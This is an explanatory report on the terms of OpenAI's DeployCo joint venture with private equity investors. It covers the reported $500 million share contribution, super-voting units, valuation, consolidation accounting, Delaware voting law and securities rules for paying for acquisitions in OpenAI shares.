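# OpenAI's share contribution and super-voting control in the DeployCo joint venture

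## The deal and how its terms became known

The OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo) is a joint venture between OpenAI and 19 outside firms led by the private equity firm TPG. It launched on 11 May 2026 and sends engineers into other companies to build AI systems there. The outside investors put in about $4 billion. OpenAI's side of the deal became public on 22 April 2026, when the Financial Times published *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture*. Unnamed people told the newspaper that OpenAI would pay with $500 million of its own equity, could add $1 billion later, and would hold ownership units in DeployCo that carry extra votes. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that it owns most of DeployCo and controls it, but did not mention how it paid or how the votes are divided. No copy of the agreement has been made public, so most of the known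 terms come from press reports from March to May 2026.

### The company and its investors

A joint venture is a business that two or more parties set up and own together, usually because each has something the others lack. OpenAI has the models and the engineers who know them. The investors have money, and many also have influence over companies that might become customers.

DeployCo is a limited liability company (LLC) registered in Delaware. An LLC's owners can lose what they invest but are not normally liable for the company's debts. They set most of their own rules in a contract that covers who votes, who gets paid first and who may sell. Delaware requires only a short public certificate with the company's name and registered agent. The contract can stay private, so outsiders may know little about the terms even when a company is worth billions of dollars. The Financial Times called DeployCo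 a "Delaware-listed LLC", meaning that it is registered there, not that its units trade on a stock exchange.

Private equity firms raise money from pension funds, insurers and other large investors, buy companies, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. While a firm owns a company, it can replace the managers, cut costs or press for new software. A deal with one firm can therefore give a software seller access to dozens of businesses. OpenAI says DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

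Press reports value DeployCo at both $10 billion and $14 billion, and the two figures are consistent. The first is the pre-money valuation, what the parties take the company to be worth just before new investment, and the second is the post-money valuation, which adds the investment of roughly $4 billion. Axios, in *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion*, put the larger number in its headline and the smaller one in its text. Private Equity Wire, in *OpenAI launches $10bn AI deployment venture with PE partners*, used the smaller number and noted that it excluded the committed capital. Some summaries omitted that note. For example, TahawulTech, in *OpenAI finalises joint venture to support AI deployments* (2026), wrote that DeployCo had raised more than $4 billion "to value the new company at $10 billion", which readers could easily take to mean that the $10 billion included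 the $4 billion.

Either way, the valuation is a negotiated price. In April, DeployCo had only begun to hire its own staff, so the figure reflects what the parties expected the business to become.

### Why OpenAI wanted engineers inside client companies

Many companies that buy access to OpenAI's models struggle to get much work out of them. OpenAI's executives speak of a "capability overhang", meaning the models can already do far more than customers use them for. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, told sales staff in April that the main bottleneck was "whether companies can deploy it", according to the Financial Times.

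OpenAI's remedy is the forward deployed engineer, a software developer who works inside the customer's organisation. The US software company Palantir pioneered the practice. According to OpenAI, engineers on a typical DeployCo job first identify where AI could add the most value, then work with the client's managers to choose a few workflows. They then build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and controls.

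*全力推动企业部署AI* (Zhao Ying, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a credit-risk tool that a team at the Spanish bank BBVA had worked on alone for months. An OpenAI engineer then helped redesign it, partly by adding AI agents that check other agents' output, and its accuracy rose from under 60 per cent to 80 per cent. BBVA is also a founding investor in DeployCo, so it has an interest in how this work is portrayed.

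OpenAI also had financial motives. Engineers on site are expensive, and two people familiar with the talks told Reuters reporters Vinn and Hu that a separate venture could absorb much of that cost. This would ease the pressure on OpenAI's results before it offered shares to the public and let investors see the services business separately. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group pointed out another benefit, that companies find it much harder to switch to a competitor once a customised model is built into their systems. DeployCo expects to earn money from implementation fees, a share of the revenue from products it develops, and part-ownership of new products.

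OpenAI was also widely seen in the market as behind its rival Anthropic in selling to companies. One insider told Reuters that business customers accounted for $10 billion of OpenAI's $25 billion in annualised revenue at the end of February 2026. Anthropic was courting private equity firms for a similar venture at the same time.

### From the first reports to the launch

The talks became public on 16 March 2026, when Reuters reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026) that OpenAI was negotiating with TPG, Advent International, Bain Capital and Brookfield Asset Management. Citing four people familiar with the talks, Reuters said the investors would commit about $4 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $10 billion. TPG would put in the most, and all four firms would get board seats and preferred equity, which is paid out before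 ordinary equity. Bloomberg, in *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026), gave the same investment and valuation figures that day, also from unnamed sources. OpenAI declined to comment on the venture, but Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told Reuters on the record that the company was "building a deployment arm", without giving any terms.

A week later, on 23 March, Vinn and Hu reported that OpenAI was offering the firms a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5 per cent and early access to new models. They also reported that at least two private equity firms had turned down both OpenAI's venture and Anthropic's. These included Thoma Bravo, one of the largest investors in software, whose managing partner questioned the long-term profits. Other sceptics asked why a large buyout firm should commit capital when it could already deal with the AI companies directly.

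None of the March reports explained what OpenAI would contribute. On 22 April, the Financial Times reported OpenAI's contribution, the super-voting units, a five-year commitment by the investors and an expected closing in early May. It identified Brad Lightcap, until recently OpenAI's chief operating officer, as the manager of the new company. OpenAI and the five investors named in the article declined to comment. Palyekar, who summarised the article for Reuters the same day, wrote that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

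On 4 May Bloomberg reported that the venture had raised more than $4 billion. The Decoder, in *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture*, attributed the count of 19 investors to one anonymous Bloomberg source. The Next Web, in *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026), wrote that OpenAI had confirmed the closing, though it quoted no statement from OpenAI. OpenAI's own announcement of 11 May is more reliable. In it, OpenAI gave the venture its formal name and said it had agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm that would bring about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.

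OpenAI also published a list of partners, which has 15 names on it:

- TPG leads the group.
- Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield are "co-lead founding partners".
- B Capital, BBVA, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus and WCAS are founding partners.
- Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey & Company, all consulting or systems firms, are investors as well. Bain & Company is a separate business from Bain Capital.

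That leaves four of the 19 unnamed. One may be Dragoneer Investment Group, which Bloomberg's sources had mentioned a week earlier, according to TahawulTech. Axios noted that Goldman Sachs was the only firm to back both DeployCo and Anthropic's comparable venture.

The parties' law firms have added little to the press reports. Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* identifies the firm as OpenAI's adviser but gives no terms, and Cleary Gottlieb's *BBVA's Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026) gives none either. Ropes & Gray, which acted for Advent and Bain Capital, mentions commercial agreements that the press had not reported and says it used a separate team for them. Advent, Bain and Brookfield negotiated these agreements in addition to the ownership contract, so their relationship with OpenAI does not rest on that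 contract alone.

### Reported terms and confirmed terms

OpenAI's announcement settles fewer of the terms than its length might suggest. The table sets each reported term against it.

| Term | Who reported it, and on what authority | Did OpenAI confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| About $4 billion from outside investors | Reuters, Bloomberg and the Financial Times, all from unnamed people | Largely. It gave "more than $4 billion of initial investment" without a breakdown by investor |
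| OpenAI owns a majority | Financial Times, no source given for this point | Yes: "majority-owned and controlled". It gave no percentage |
| OpenAI has control | Private Equity Wire, relaying Bloomberg | Yes, in the same phrase. It did not explain the means of control |
| Super-voting units for OpenAI | Financial Times, one person with knowledge of the structure | No mention |
| Share contribution of $500 million | Financial Times, people with knowledge of the matter | No mention |
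| Option for OpenAI to add $1 billion | Financial Times, the same people | No mention |
| DeployCo may use OpenAI shares to buy technology | Financial Times, no source given for this point | No mention. It said the initial investment would pay for growth and acquisitions |
| Pre-money valuation of $10 billion | Reuters, two people; Bloomberg, unnamed people; Axios, no source given | No mention |
| Preferred equity for the investors | Reuters, three people | No mention |
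| Guaranteed return of 17.5 per cent | Vinn and Hu, two people; the Financial Times, which added that the rate is annual | No mention |
| Return cap | Axios, no source given | No mention |
| Five-year commitment by investors | Financial Times, unnamed people | No mention of a period |
| Board seats for the four lead firms | Reuters, people familiar with the matter, while talks continued | No mention |

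A term's absence from a press release is weak evidence against it, since companies rarely publish what they promise their investors. The Financial Times's April article gave the size of the outside investment, the early May closing and OpenAI's majority, and later reports or OpenAI itself confirmed all three, which makes its account of the share contribution and the votes more credible. But its sources spoke before the deal closed, and the parties could have changed either term in the final weeks. The article was also inconsistent about how settled the deal was, since its headline described OpenAI as "in talks" while its first sentence described it as already pledging the money.

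### Shares or cash

Later reports often blurred what OpenAI was to pay with, partly because "equity" can mean either shares in a company or cash that an investor pays for an ownership stake. The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI would put in "$500mn of its equity", and later in the article referred to "the OpenAI equity held by the joint venture", which DeployCo could use in acquisitions. Cash held by DeployCo would not be OpenAI equity, so the two passages together make sense only if DeployCo was to receive shares in OpenAI.

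Much of this was lost in retelling. Palyekar wrote that OpenAI would "invest $500 million of equity", which, without the word "its", could equally describe a cash payment. The Next Web first described a "$500m equity contribution" but later in the same article said OpenAI was committing "$1.5bn of its own capital", which most readers would take to mean money. The Decoder changed the amount as well, reporting $500 million up front and an option to add up to $1.5 billion, for a possible total of $2 billion. The Financial Times gave $1.5 billion as the total, with $500 million up front and an optional $1 billion.

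A company that pays in its own shares instead of cash keeps its money but gives up part of its ownership.

The form of the optional $1 billion is unknown. The Financial Times wrote only that OpenAI could "add a further $1bn at a later date". The preceding sentence is about equity, so shares are a natural guess, but the wording also allows for cash or a mixture. Treating the whole $1.5 billion as OpenAI shares is therefore an assumption.

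### Disclosures since the launch

The full terms are most likely to appear in a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI said it had filed preliminary paperwork for a public share sale with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, as the Associated Press reported in *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026). The filing was confidential, so the regulator's staff can review a draft before the public sees it. US rules require the company to publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors, and the published version would have to describe the DeployCo terms if they were material to OpenAI's finances.

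That stage now seems distant. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in an interview on 11 September, OpenAI's chief executive ruled out a public offering in 2026 and called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given the concerns about AI safety.

Other reports on OpenAI's finances have not clarified the deal's terms. The news site The Information reviewed OpenAI's financial statements in June, and *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) summarised the findings, but the statements stop at 31 March, more than a month before DeployCo launched. News of DeployCo since then has mostly concerned its growth. For example, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) covered its second acquisition, of an applied-AI firm, on 8 July. Several of the outside investors, including TPG, Goldman Sachs and BBVA, are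 listed companies with their own reporting duties, so details could also emerge from their filings, though a stake that is small relative to the rest of their business may never receive more than a brief mention.

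## How OpenAI pays in shares instead of cash

An investor can pay for units in a Delaware LLC with cash, property or services, and shares in another company count as property. The Financial Times account implies that OpenAI gives DeployCo shares in itself, either newly issued or already held by OpenAI, and receives units in return. The Next Web wrote that the $500 million contribution was due "at close", in early May 2026, though OpenAI has not said publicly that it delivered the shares.

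The shares are probably those of OpenAI Group PBC. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* names this as the company SoftBank invests in. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Delaware law lets directors accept property, such as DeployCo units, as payment for new shares. Their valuation of the property is final unless someone proves fraud, so OpenAI's board could itself value the units at $500 million.

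### Who bears the cost, and when

The exchange leaves OpenAI's cash unchanged but dilutes its existing shareholders. SoftBank, for example, owned about 13 per cent of OpenAI in November 2026, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese business news report. If OpenAI is worth $852 billion and issues another $500 million of shares, a 13 per cent holding shrinks to 12.992 per cent.

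OpenAI's existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company after the exchange, but they don't necessarily lose money. If the DeployCo units are worth $500 million, OpenAI has gained an asset equal in value to the shares it gave up, and the increase in the company's value offsets their smaller percentage. Shareholders lose if the units were worth less than that at the time of the exchange, or if the OpenAI shares later rise by more than the units do.

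Much of the dilution also happens only when DeployCo spends the shares. OpenAI owns more than half of DeployCo, so OpenAI's shareholders indirectly own more than half of the shares while DeployCo holds them. When DeployCo uses them to buy a business, the seller owns them outright, and OpenAI's shareholders instead have a majority interest in what DeployCo bought.

### What the contribution was worth in spring 2026

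OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so the best guide to their price is the latest funding round. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. More investors joined, and the round closed on 31 March with $122 billion committed. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026) describes the $852 billion as post-money, which matches the sum of the pre-money valuation and the money committed.

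At that valuation, $500 million is 0.059 per cent of OpenAI. If OpenAI paid the full $1.5 billion in shares, they would amount to 0.176 per cent.

These percentages are slightly too low, because the $852 billion includes money that OpenAI had not yet received when DeployCo launched. SoftBank was paying its $30 billion in three equal parts, two of which were due in July and October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) adds that $35 billion of Amazon's investment depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without SoftBank's remaining $20 billion and Amazon's $35 billion, OpenAI would have been worth $797 billion at the same share price, and the contribution would still be only 0.063 per cent of that, or 0.188 per cent with the option included.

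### What the same shares were worth in November

OpenAI's next funding round valued the company higher, at $1.25 trillion, according to a source cited in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The source said on 6 November that OpenAI had closed the first $11 billion of the round. Neither Reuters nor later coverage specifies whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money. A post-money figure would include the new investors' cash, which adds nothing to the value of the older shares.

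The number of shares also matters. If OpenAI issued many new shares between March and November, for instance to staff or to the owners of companies it bought, then each share is a smaller slice of the $1.25 trillion. The calculation is:

value in November = value in spring × (November pre-money valuation ÷ $852 billion) ÷ (1 + growth in the number of shares)

SoftBank's payments in July and October do not count as growth here, because OpenAI priced those shares at the $730 billion pre-money valuation and the $852 billion already includes them. The $852 billion also includes the shares Amazon would receive for its conditional $35 billion. If the November valuation left those shares out, it was divided among fewer shares, so each one was worth more.

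No public report gives the growth in the number of shares, so the 5 per cent in the table is only an illustration.

| Assumption about the $1.25 trillion | $500 million of shares becomes | $1.5 billion of shares becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money, Amazon's conditional shares left out | $765 million | $2.29 billion |
| Pre-money, same number of shares | $734 million | $2.20 billion |
| Post-money, including $11 billion of new cash | $727 million | $2.18 billion |
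| Post-money, including $20 billion of new cash | $722 million | $2.17 billion |
| Post-money, including $20 billion, with 5 per cent more shares | $687 million | $2.06 billion |

On these assumptions, a fixed number of shares rose in value by 37 to 53 per cent in about six months. The last column applies only if OpenAI had contributed the whole $1.5 billion in shares in the spring.

Reports also disagree about how much OpenAI has raised in the new round. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) relayed a CNBC figure of $15 billion on 12 November. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report of 1 December that still put the amount at about $11 billion. The $4 billion difference would change the value of DeployCo's shares by only about $2 million.

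A bigger doubt is whether many investors would buy OpenAI shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation. According to Faisal, OpenAI first sought $30 billion of new money in September, at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut the target to as much as $20 billion at the lower valuation, then gave investors more time to commit. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients had shown interest. DeployCo might therefore get less than the table suggests if it tried to sell its OpenAI shares.

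### A dollar amount or a number of shares

The press reports give the contribution in dollars, but DeployCo can only receive a number of shares. The contract must therefore set a method and a date for converting the dollar amount into shares, but none of the reports describes either.

If OpenAI delivered all the shares at closing, the two sides would have converted $500 million into shares at an agreed price, probably based on the $852 billion valuation. DeployCo would then own a fixed number of shares, and the value of its holding would change with the share price. By November the holding would have been worth roughly $690 million to $765 million.

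The contract could instead require OpenAI to deliver $500 million of shares over time, with each batch valued at the share price on the day of delivery. If the price rose, OpenAI could meet the obligation with fewer shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $500 million would be 0.04 per cent of the company, compared with about 0.12 per cent if OpenAI's value fell to half the spring level.

DeployCo bears the risk of a change in share price if the number of shares is fixed, while OpenAI's other shareholders bear it until delivery if the dollar amount is fixed. Contracts for payment in shares often combine the two, for example by fixing the dollar amount but capping the number of shares the payer may have to issue.

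### The option on a further $1 billion

According to the Financial Times, the option belongs to OpenAI, so DeployCo and its outside investors cannot demand the money. DeployCo can count on only the first $500 million.

A right to buy DeployCo units is worth more to OpenAI than a duty to buy them, because OpenAI can see how DeployCo performs before deciding. Suppose the contract lets OpenAI buy $1 billion of units at the launch price, and the units are equally likely to double or halve in value. If they double, OpenAI pays $1 billion for units worth $2 billion and gains $1 billion. If they halve, it doesn't buy and loses nothing, so its average gain is $500 million. If OpenAI had to buy in both cases, it would lose $500 million when the units halved, and its average gain would fall to $250 million.

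That advantage would hurt the outside investors, because their units would lose value when OpenAI bought units for less than they were worth. If DeployCo ran into trouble and badly needed another $1 billion, OpenAI would have the least financial reason to provide it.

This example depends on a fixed price for the units, and the price is not public. If OpenAI must pay whatever the units are worth at the time, the option gives it no discount. OpenAI could still benefit by choosing a time when DeployCo had a promising use for the money, or when OpenAI's shares were expensive. At the spring valuation, $1 billion of shares is 0.117 per cent of OpenAI, but at a valuation of $1.25 trillion it is 0.08 per cent.

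The contract might also exchange a fixed number of OpenAI shares for a fixed number of units. OpenAI would then want to make the swap only if the units had risen by more than its own shares. On the assumptions above, the shares gained at least a third between spring and November, so the units would have needed to rise by more than a third over the same period.

### How the shares appear in OpenAI's accounts

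Under the US accounting rules for consolidation (Accounting Standards Codification Topic 810, or ASC 810), a parent company adds a subsidiary's assets, debts and revenue to its own, then removes anything the two owe to or own in each other. OpenAI says it owns most of DeployCo and controls it, which suggests that it will consolidate the company, although some veto rights for outside investors can prevent this.

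Under ASC 810, a parent's shares held by its subsidiary "shall not be treated as outstanding shares" in the group's balance sheet. The group shows them as treasury shares, the term for shares a company has bought back. The textbook chapter *Treasury Stock* explains that a company cannot own part of itself, so the accounts subtract these shares from shareholders' equity instead of listing them as an asset. Deloitte's *Attribution of Income in the Presence of Reciprocal Interests* adds that the group should generally treat all such shares this way even if outsiders own part of the subsidiary. The outside investors' stake in DeployCo therefore does not change the treatment.

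OpenAI records $500 million of DeployCo units on its own books, and DeployCo records $500 million of OpenAI shares. Both entries cancel out when OpenAI combines the two sets of books, so the share contribution barely affects the group's main figures. The combined books still include the outside investors' cash and their claims on DeployCo. If DeployCo's OpenAI shares rise in value from $500 million to $700 million, the group does not report a $200 million profit.

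The group counts the shares as outstanding again when DeployCo passes them to someone outside the group. If DeployCo buys a software firm with OpenAI shares that were worth $200 million in the spring and $290 million on the day of the purchase, the group records a purchase price of $290 million.

Exercising the option would also create no profit or loss for OpenAI. It would increase OpenAI's stake in a company it already controlled, and ASC 810 treats such changes as transactions among owners, as Deloitte's *Changes in a Parent's Ownership Interest Without an Accompanying Change in Control* explains.

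DeployCo's tax status is not public. US law treats an LLC with several owners as a partnership unless it chooses to be taxed as a corporation. Either way, OpenAI would normally owe no tax on the contribution, because section 1032 of the Internal Revenue Code exempts a corporation's gains when it exchanges its own shares for property. If DeployCo is a partnership and spends the shares, the outside investors could owe tax on part of any rise in the shares' value since the contribution.

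### Whether DeployCo could vote its OpenAI shares

Section 160(c) of the Delaware General Corporation Law bars a corporation from voting its own shares, because its managers could otherwise use shareholders' money to keep themselves in office. The bar also applies to shares held by "another corporation" if the corporation that issued them holds, directly or indirectly, a majority of the votes that elect the holder's directors. None of these shares count towards a quorum, the minimum needed for a valid meeting.

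If DeployCo were a corporation, it almost certainly could not vote its OpenAI shares, because OpenAI controls it. But DeployCo is an LLC. It has units instead of shares and need not have directors, so on a literal reading section 160(c) does not cover it. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many other states follow, avoids this gap by referring to any "entity" in which the company holds most of the voting power.

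Delaware's courts have not always read the section literally. The leading case is *Speiser v. Baker*, which the state's Court of Chancery decided in 1987. Health Med owned about 42 per cent of a public company, Health Chem. Through a subsidiary, Health Chem held preferred stock that could convert into about 95 per cent of Health Med but carried only about 9 per cent of Health Med's votes at the time. Health Chem therefore lacked the majority of votes that the statute requires.

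Chancellor William Allen still refused to dismiss the claim that Health Med could not vote its Health Chem shares. He looked to the law's purpose, which was to stop the people in charge of a corporation from using its own capital to keep control of it. On that view, shares can "belong" to a corporation even if the company that holds them does not meet the literal definition of a subsidiary.

The same reasoning could easily apply to DeployCo, because OpenAI supplied the shares DeployCo holds and also controls DeployCo. A Delaware court would probably not let DeployCo vote those shares. But *Speiser* does not settle the point, because both companies in that case were corporations and the court ruled before trial.

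The answer matters little in practice because even $1.5 billion of shares would carry less than 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's votes if every share had one vote, and OpenAI may have contributed non-voting shares. The Associated Press also notes that a nonprofit still technically controls OpenAI. Section 160(c) would stop applying once DeployCo transferred the shares to an outside seller, who could cast any votes the shares carried.

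The section removes only the voting rights, so DeployCo could still receive dividends on its OpenAI shares, even though the group accounts list them as treasury shares.

### Saving cash or giving away future gains

One argument for paying in shares is that OpenAI loses money heavily. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from the company's audited accounts, which he says the Financial Times independently verified. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, repeated the main figures but was wary of them because they had leaked.

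The net loss attributable to OpenAI was larger still, at $38.53 billion. Much of it came from a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the estimated value of certain investors' claims, which Zitron connects to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Other owners bore part of the overall loss, so the charge can exceed the net loss attributable to OpenAI. This charge does not use up cash, so the net loss is a poor guide to whether OpenAI could have afforded $500 million.

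Cash burn, the amount a company's bank balance falls when new funding is excluded, is a better measure. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI: Waiting for $1 Trillion*, an analyst note for the data firm PitchBook, puts it at $8 billion in 2025. He attributes most of the gap between this and the operating loss to noncash costs, which used no money that year. Pay in shares is a common example. OpenAI burned another $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projected about $27 billion for the full year.

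At that rate, $500 million covers about a week of OpenAI's cash burn, and $1.5 billion about three weeks. OpenAI ended 2025 with almost $25 billion in cash, by Zitron's account, and investors committed $122 billion more in March, so it could have paid DeployCo in cash. Paying in shares saves cash, but too little to explain the choice by itself.

DeployCo also needed cash from OpenAI less than most new companies would have, because it was about to receive roughly $4 billion from the outside investors, enough to pay engineers and rent for years. OpenAI's shares gave it a second way to pay for acquisitions, which the other investors could not provide.

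The main argument against paying in shares is that OpenAI gives away part of its future growth. Its valuation has risen quickly. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* implies a value of up to $300 billion in 2025, with $260 billion pre-money and as much as $40 billion of new investment. By that October, staff were selling shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk's SpaceX* (2025). By the end of March 2026 the valuation was $852 billion, though new money accounts for some of the increase. A company that expects to keep growing like this has good reason to keep its shares and spend cash.

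If OpenAI gave DeployCo a fixed number of shares in May, those shares had gained roughly $190 million to $265 million in value by November. As long as DeployCo keeps the shares, more than half of that gain still belongs indirectly to OpenAI, and at most about $130 million belongs to the outside investors. The return cap could reduce the investors' part further. Sellers who accept OpenAI shares for their businesses would keep any later gains.

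The objection is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI gets much of its cash by selling shares. If it had sold another $500 million of shares in the March round and paid DeployCo with the proceeds, its shareholders would have been diluted just as much, and the buyers would have made the same gains. Paying in shares is clearly more expensive only if the alternative was cash that OpenAI did not need for anything else, or a loan on good terms.

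The share price could also fall. Rolfes argued in July that OpenAI had put off its public offering because investors would not yet pay $1 trillion for the company. The November valuation was well above that, but OpenAI has struggled to find enough buyers at the new price. If the shares drop below their spring value before DeployCo spends them, OpenAI's contribution will be worth less than $500 million, and the outside investors will share the loss.

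Cash is likely to become more valuable to OpenAI in the meantime. Rolfes reports that the company projects its operating cash burn will rise to $63 billion in 2027. If new investors remain hard to find, being able to add $1 billion to DeployCo in shares could matter more than the money OpenAI saved in May, provided the contract allows it to use the option that way.

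## How DeployCo can buy technology with OpenAI shares

The Financial Times reported that DeployCo's OpenAI shares "could be used" in future deals to acquire technology and intellectual property. The newspaper named no target or price, and no public report up to early December 2026 describes DeployCo buying anything with OpenAI shares.

DeployCo can also pay for technology in cash from the outside investors' $4 billion, part of which OpenAI intends for acquisitions. At the spring valuation, $500 million of OpenAI shares made up about 11 per cent of the combined $4.5 billion. The cash also has to cover salaries and other running costs, which DeployCo cannot easily pay in shares of a private company, so using shares for acquisitions leaves more cash for those costs.

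### How a purchase in private shares works

The buyer and seller first agree on what the business is worth in dollars and how much of the price the buyer will pay in shares. They then value each share, usually starting from the price in OpenAI's latest funding round. Investors in such rounds often receive preferred shares, which are paid out before common shares if the company fails or is sold. A seller who is offered common shares therefore has reason to argue that they are worth less than the funding-round price.

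Regulators can take months to approve an acquisition, and OpenAI's share price may change in the meantime, so the contract must fix either a number of shares or a dollar amount, as with OpenAI's own contribution.

DeployCo would probably need OpenAI's consent to transfer the shares. Private companies usually restrict transfers to control who becomes a shareholder. OpenAI has little reason to obstruct a subsidiary it controls, but it might object to a particular seller, such as a firm whose owners also back a competitor.

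The US Securities Act of 1933 also requires a company to register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission before anyone offers them for sale, unless an exemption applies. Private companies mostly rely on Rule 506(b) of Regulation D, which lets them sell to any number of accredited investors and up to 35 others. An individual can qualify as accredited by having an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. The company must give unaccredited buyers detailed financial information, which OpenAI may not want to disclose.

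Regulation D covers only sales by the company that issued the shares, so DeployCo could not use it to pass on OpenAI shares it already owns. Section 4(a)(7) of the Act, which covers private resales, excludes subsidiaries of the issuer. DeployCo would probably have to rely on an older exemption for private resales, which lawyers call "section 4(a)(1½)" because it combines parts of two neighbouring provisions. Alternatively, OpenAI could issue new shares directly to the seller and settle with DeployCo separately. If the sellers live outside the United States, Regulation S may apply instead.

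These rules make share payments simplest when a firm has only a few wealthy owners. If dozens of employees also own shares or options, the buyer can pay the main owners partly in shares and everyone else in cash.

The seller then receives restricted securities under US law. Under Rule 144, someone who gets a private company's shares from the company or an affiliate must generally wait a year before reselling them to the public. DeployCo is an affiliate because OpenAI controls it, so the year would start when the seller received the shares, however long DeployCo had held them. OpenAI's own transfer restrictions could last longer.

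After the sale, the seller has a small stake in OpenAI and no stake in DeployCo, unless the contract adds one. The OpenAI shares might not carry votes, since the investment Nvidia announced in September 2025 was to be in non-voting shares, according to Caproasia, a wealth-management news site. The guaranteed return would not protect the seller, because OpenAI promised it to the outside investors in DeployCo.

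### An invented example

In a hypothetical deal, DeployCo buys a software firm for $100 million, paying half in cash and half in OpenAI shares. If both sides value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, the seller receives $50 million in cash and about 0.004 per cent of OpenAI.

The table shows how much the seller would have, before tax, if OpenAI's share price later changed by 30 per cent and the seller had kept all the shares. It also shows the result if DeployCo had paid entirely in cash or entirely in shares.

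| OpenAI's share price | Half cash, half shares | All cash | All shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 30 per cent | $115 million | $100 million | $130 million |
| Stays the same | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Falls 30 per cent | $85 million | $100 million | $70 million |

The cash halves the seller's exposure, so a 30 per cent change in the share price changes the total by 15 per cent.

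The table assumes that the shares were worth $50 million on the day of the sale. If the seller could have sold them only at 20 per cent below the funding-round price, the shares were worth $40 million and the whole payment $90 million. A seller who expected this discount could ask for $62.5 million of shares at the funding-round price, which would raise the stated price of the firm to $112.5 million. An acquisition paid for in private shares can therefore look more expensive than one paid for in cash, even when the seller is no better off.

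DeployCo's cost depends on when it received the shares. If OpenAI shares rose between spring and November as much as estimated earlier, shares worth $50 million in November were worth about $33 million to $36 million when OpenAI contributed them. DeployCo could buy more with them in November than in May, but it would give up any further rise in their value.

### Why a seller might accept OpenAI shares

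OpenAI shares can appeal to a founder more than cash because the founder keeps part of the gain if OpenAI's value rises. The shares have also been hard for most people to buy, although this is changing. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) reported on 31 March that OpenAI had sold about $3 billion of shares to individual clients of three large banks, and that several exchange-traded ARK Invest funds would soon hold some too. A seller who wants a modest stake in OpenAI may soon be able to take cash and buy into one of those funds, which would be much easier to sell than OpenAI shares.

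DeployCo could also offer its own units, but their value depends on a single new services business, and they would probably rank behind the preferred equity that the outside investors reportedly hold. OpenAI shares give the seller a stake in the whole group, including its majority interest in DeployCo. But founders who stay to run their old firm inside DeployCo have more influence over the value of its units than over OpenAI's share price. They might prefer units if they expect the services business to grow faster than the rest of OpenAI.

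The main drawback of OpenAI shares is that the seller may be unable to cash them in for a long time. Shareholders have occasionally been able to sell. For example, Caproasia reports that current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 to investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and T. Rowe Price. But OpenAI decides whether to permit such a sale and who can take part, and the owner of a newly acquired firm has no right to participate unless the contract grants it.

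A funding-round price is also a weaker guide than a market price, because it reflects a negotiation with a limited group of investors. OpenAI has struggled to fill its latest round even after lowering the valuation, so a seller in December could reasonably refuse shares at a price that many professional investors had turned down.

It is also unclear when OpenAI will list its shares. The company has ruled out 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that it now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Existing shareholders usually have to agree not to sell for about 180 days after a listing, so even if OpenAI lists in June 2027, they might not be able to sell until December. The new funding could also lengthen the wait. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI In Talks For Fresh Funding Round At Over $1.2 Trillion Valuation*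 noted that the funding could give OpenAI more flexibility over when to list, as well as money for acquisitions.

Anthropic, which is building its own AI services business, no longer has this problem because it had completed its public offering by 20 November. If it bid for the same firm, it could offer shares with a daily market price.

Tax could make the wait harder for sellers. US law lets some sellers postpone tax when they accept shares for their company. If the shares are in the buyer's parent, however, the buyer must generally be a corporation for tax purposes and at least 80 per cent owned by the parent. DeployCo is an LLC with large outside investors, so it may not qualify. An American founder could then owe tax on $50 million of shares before being able to sell any of them.

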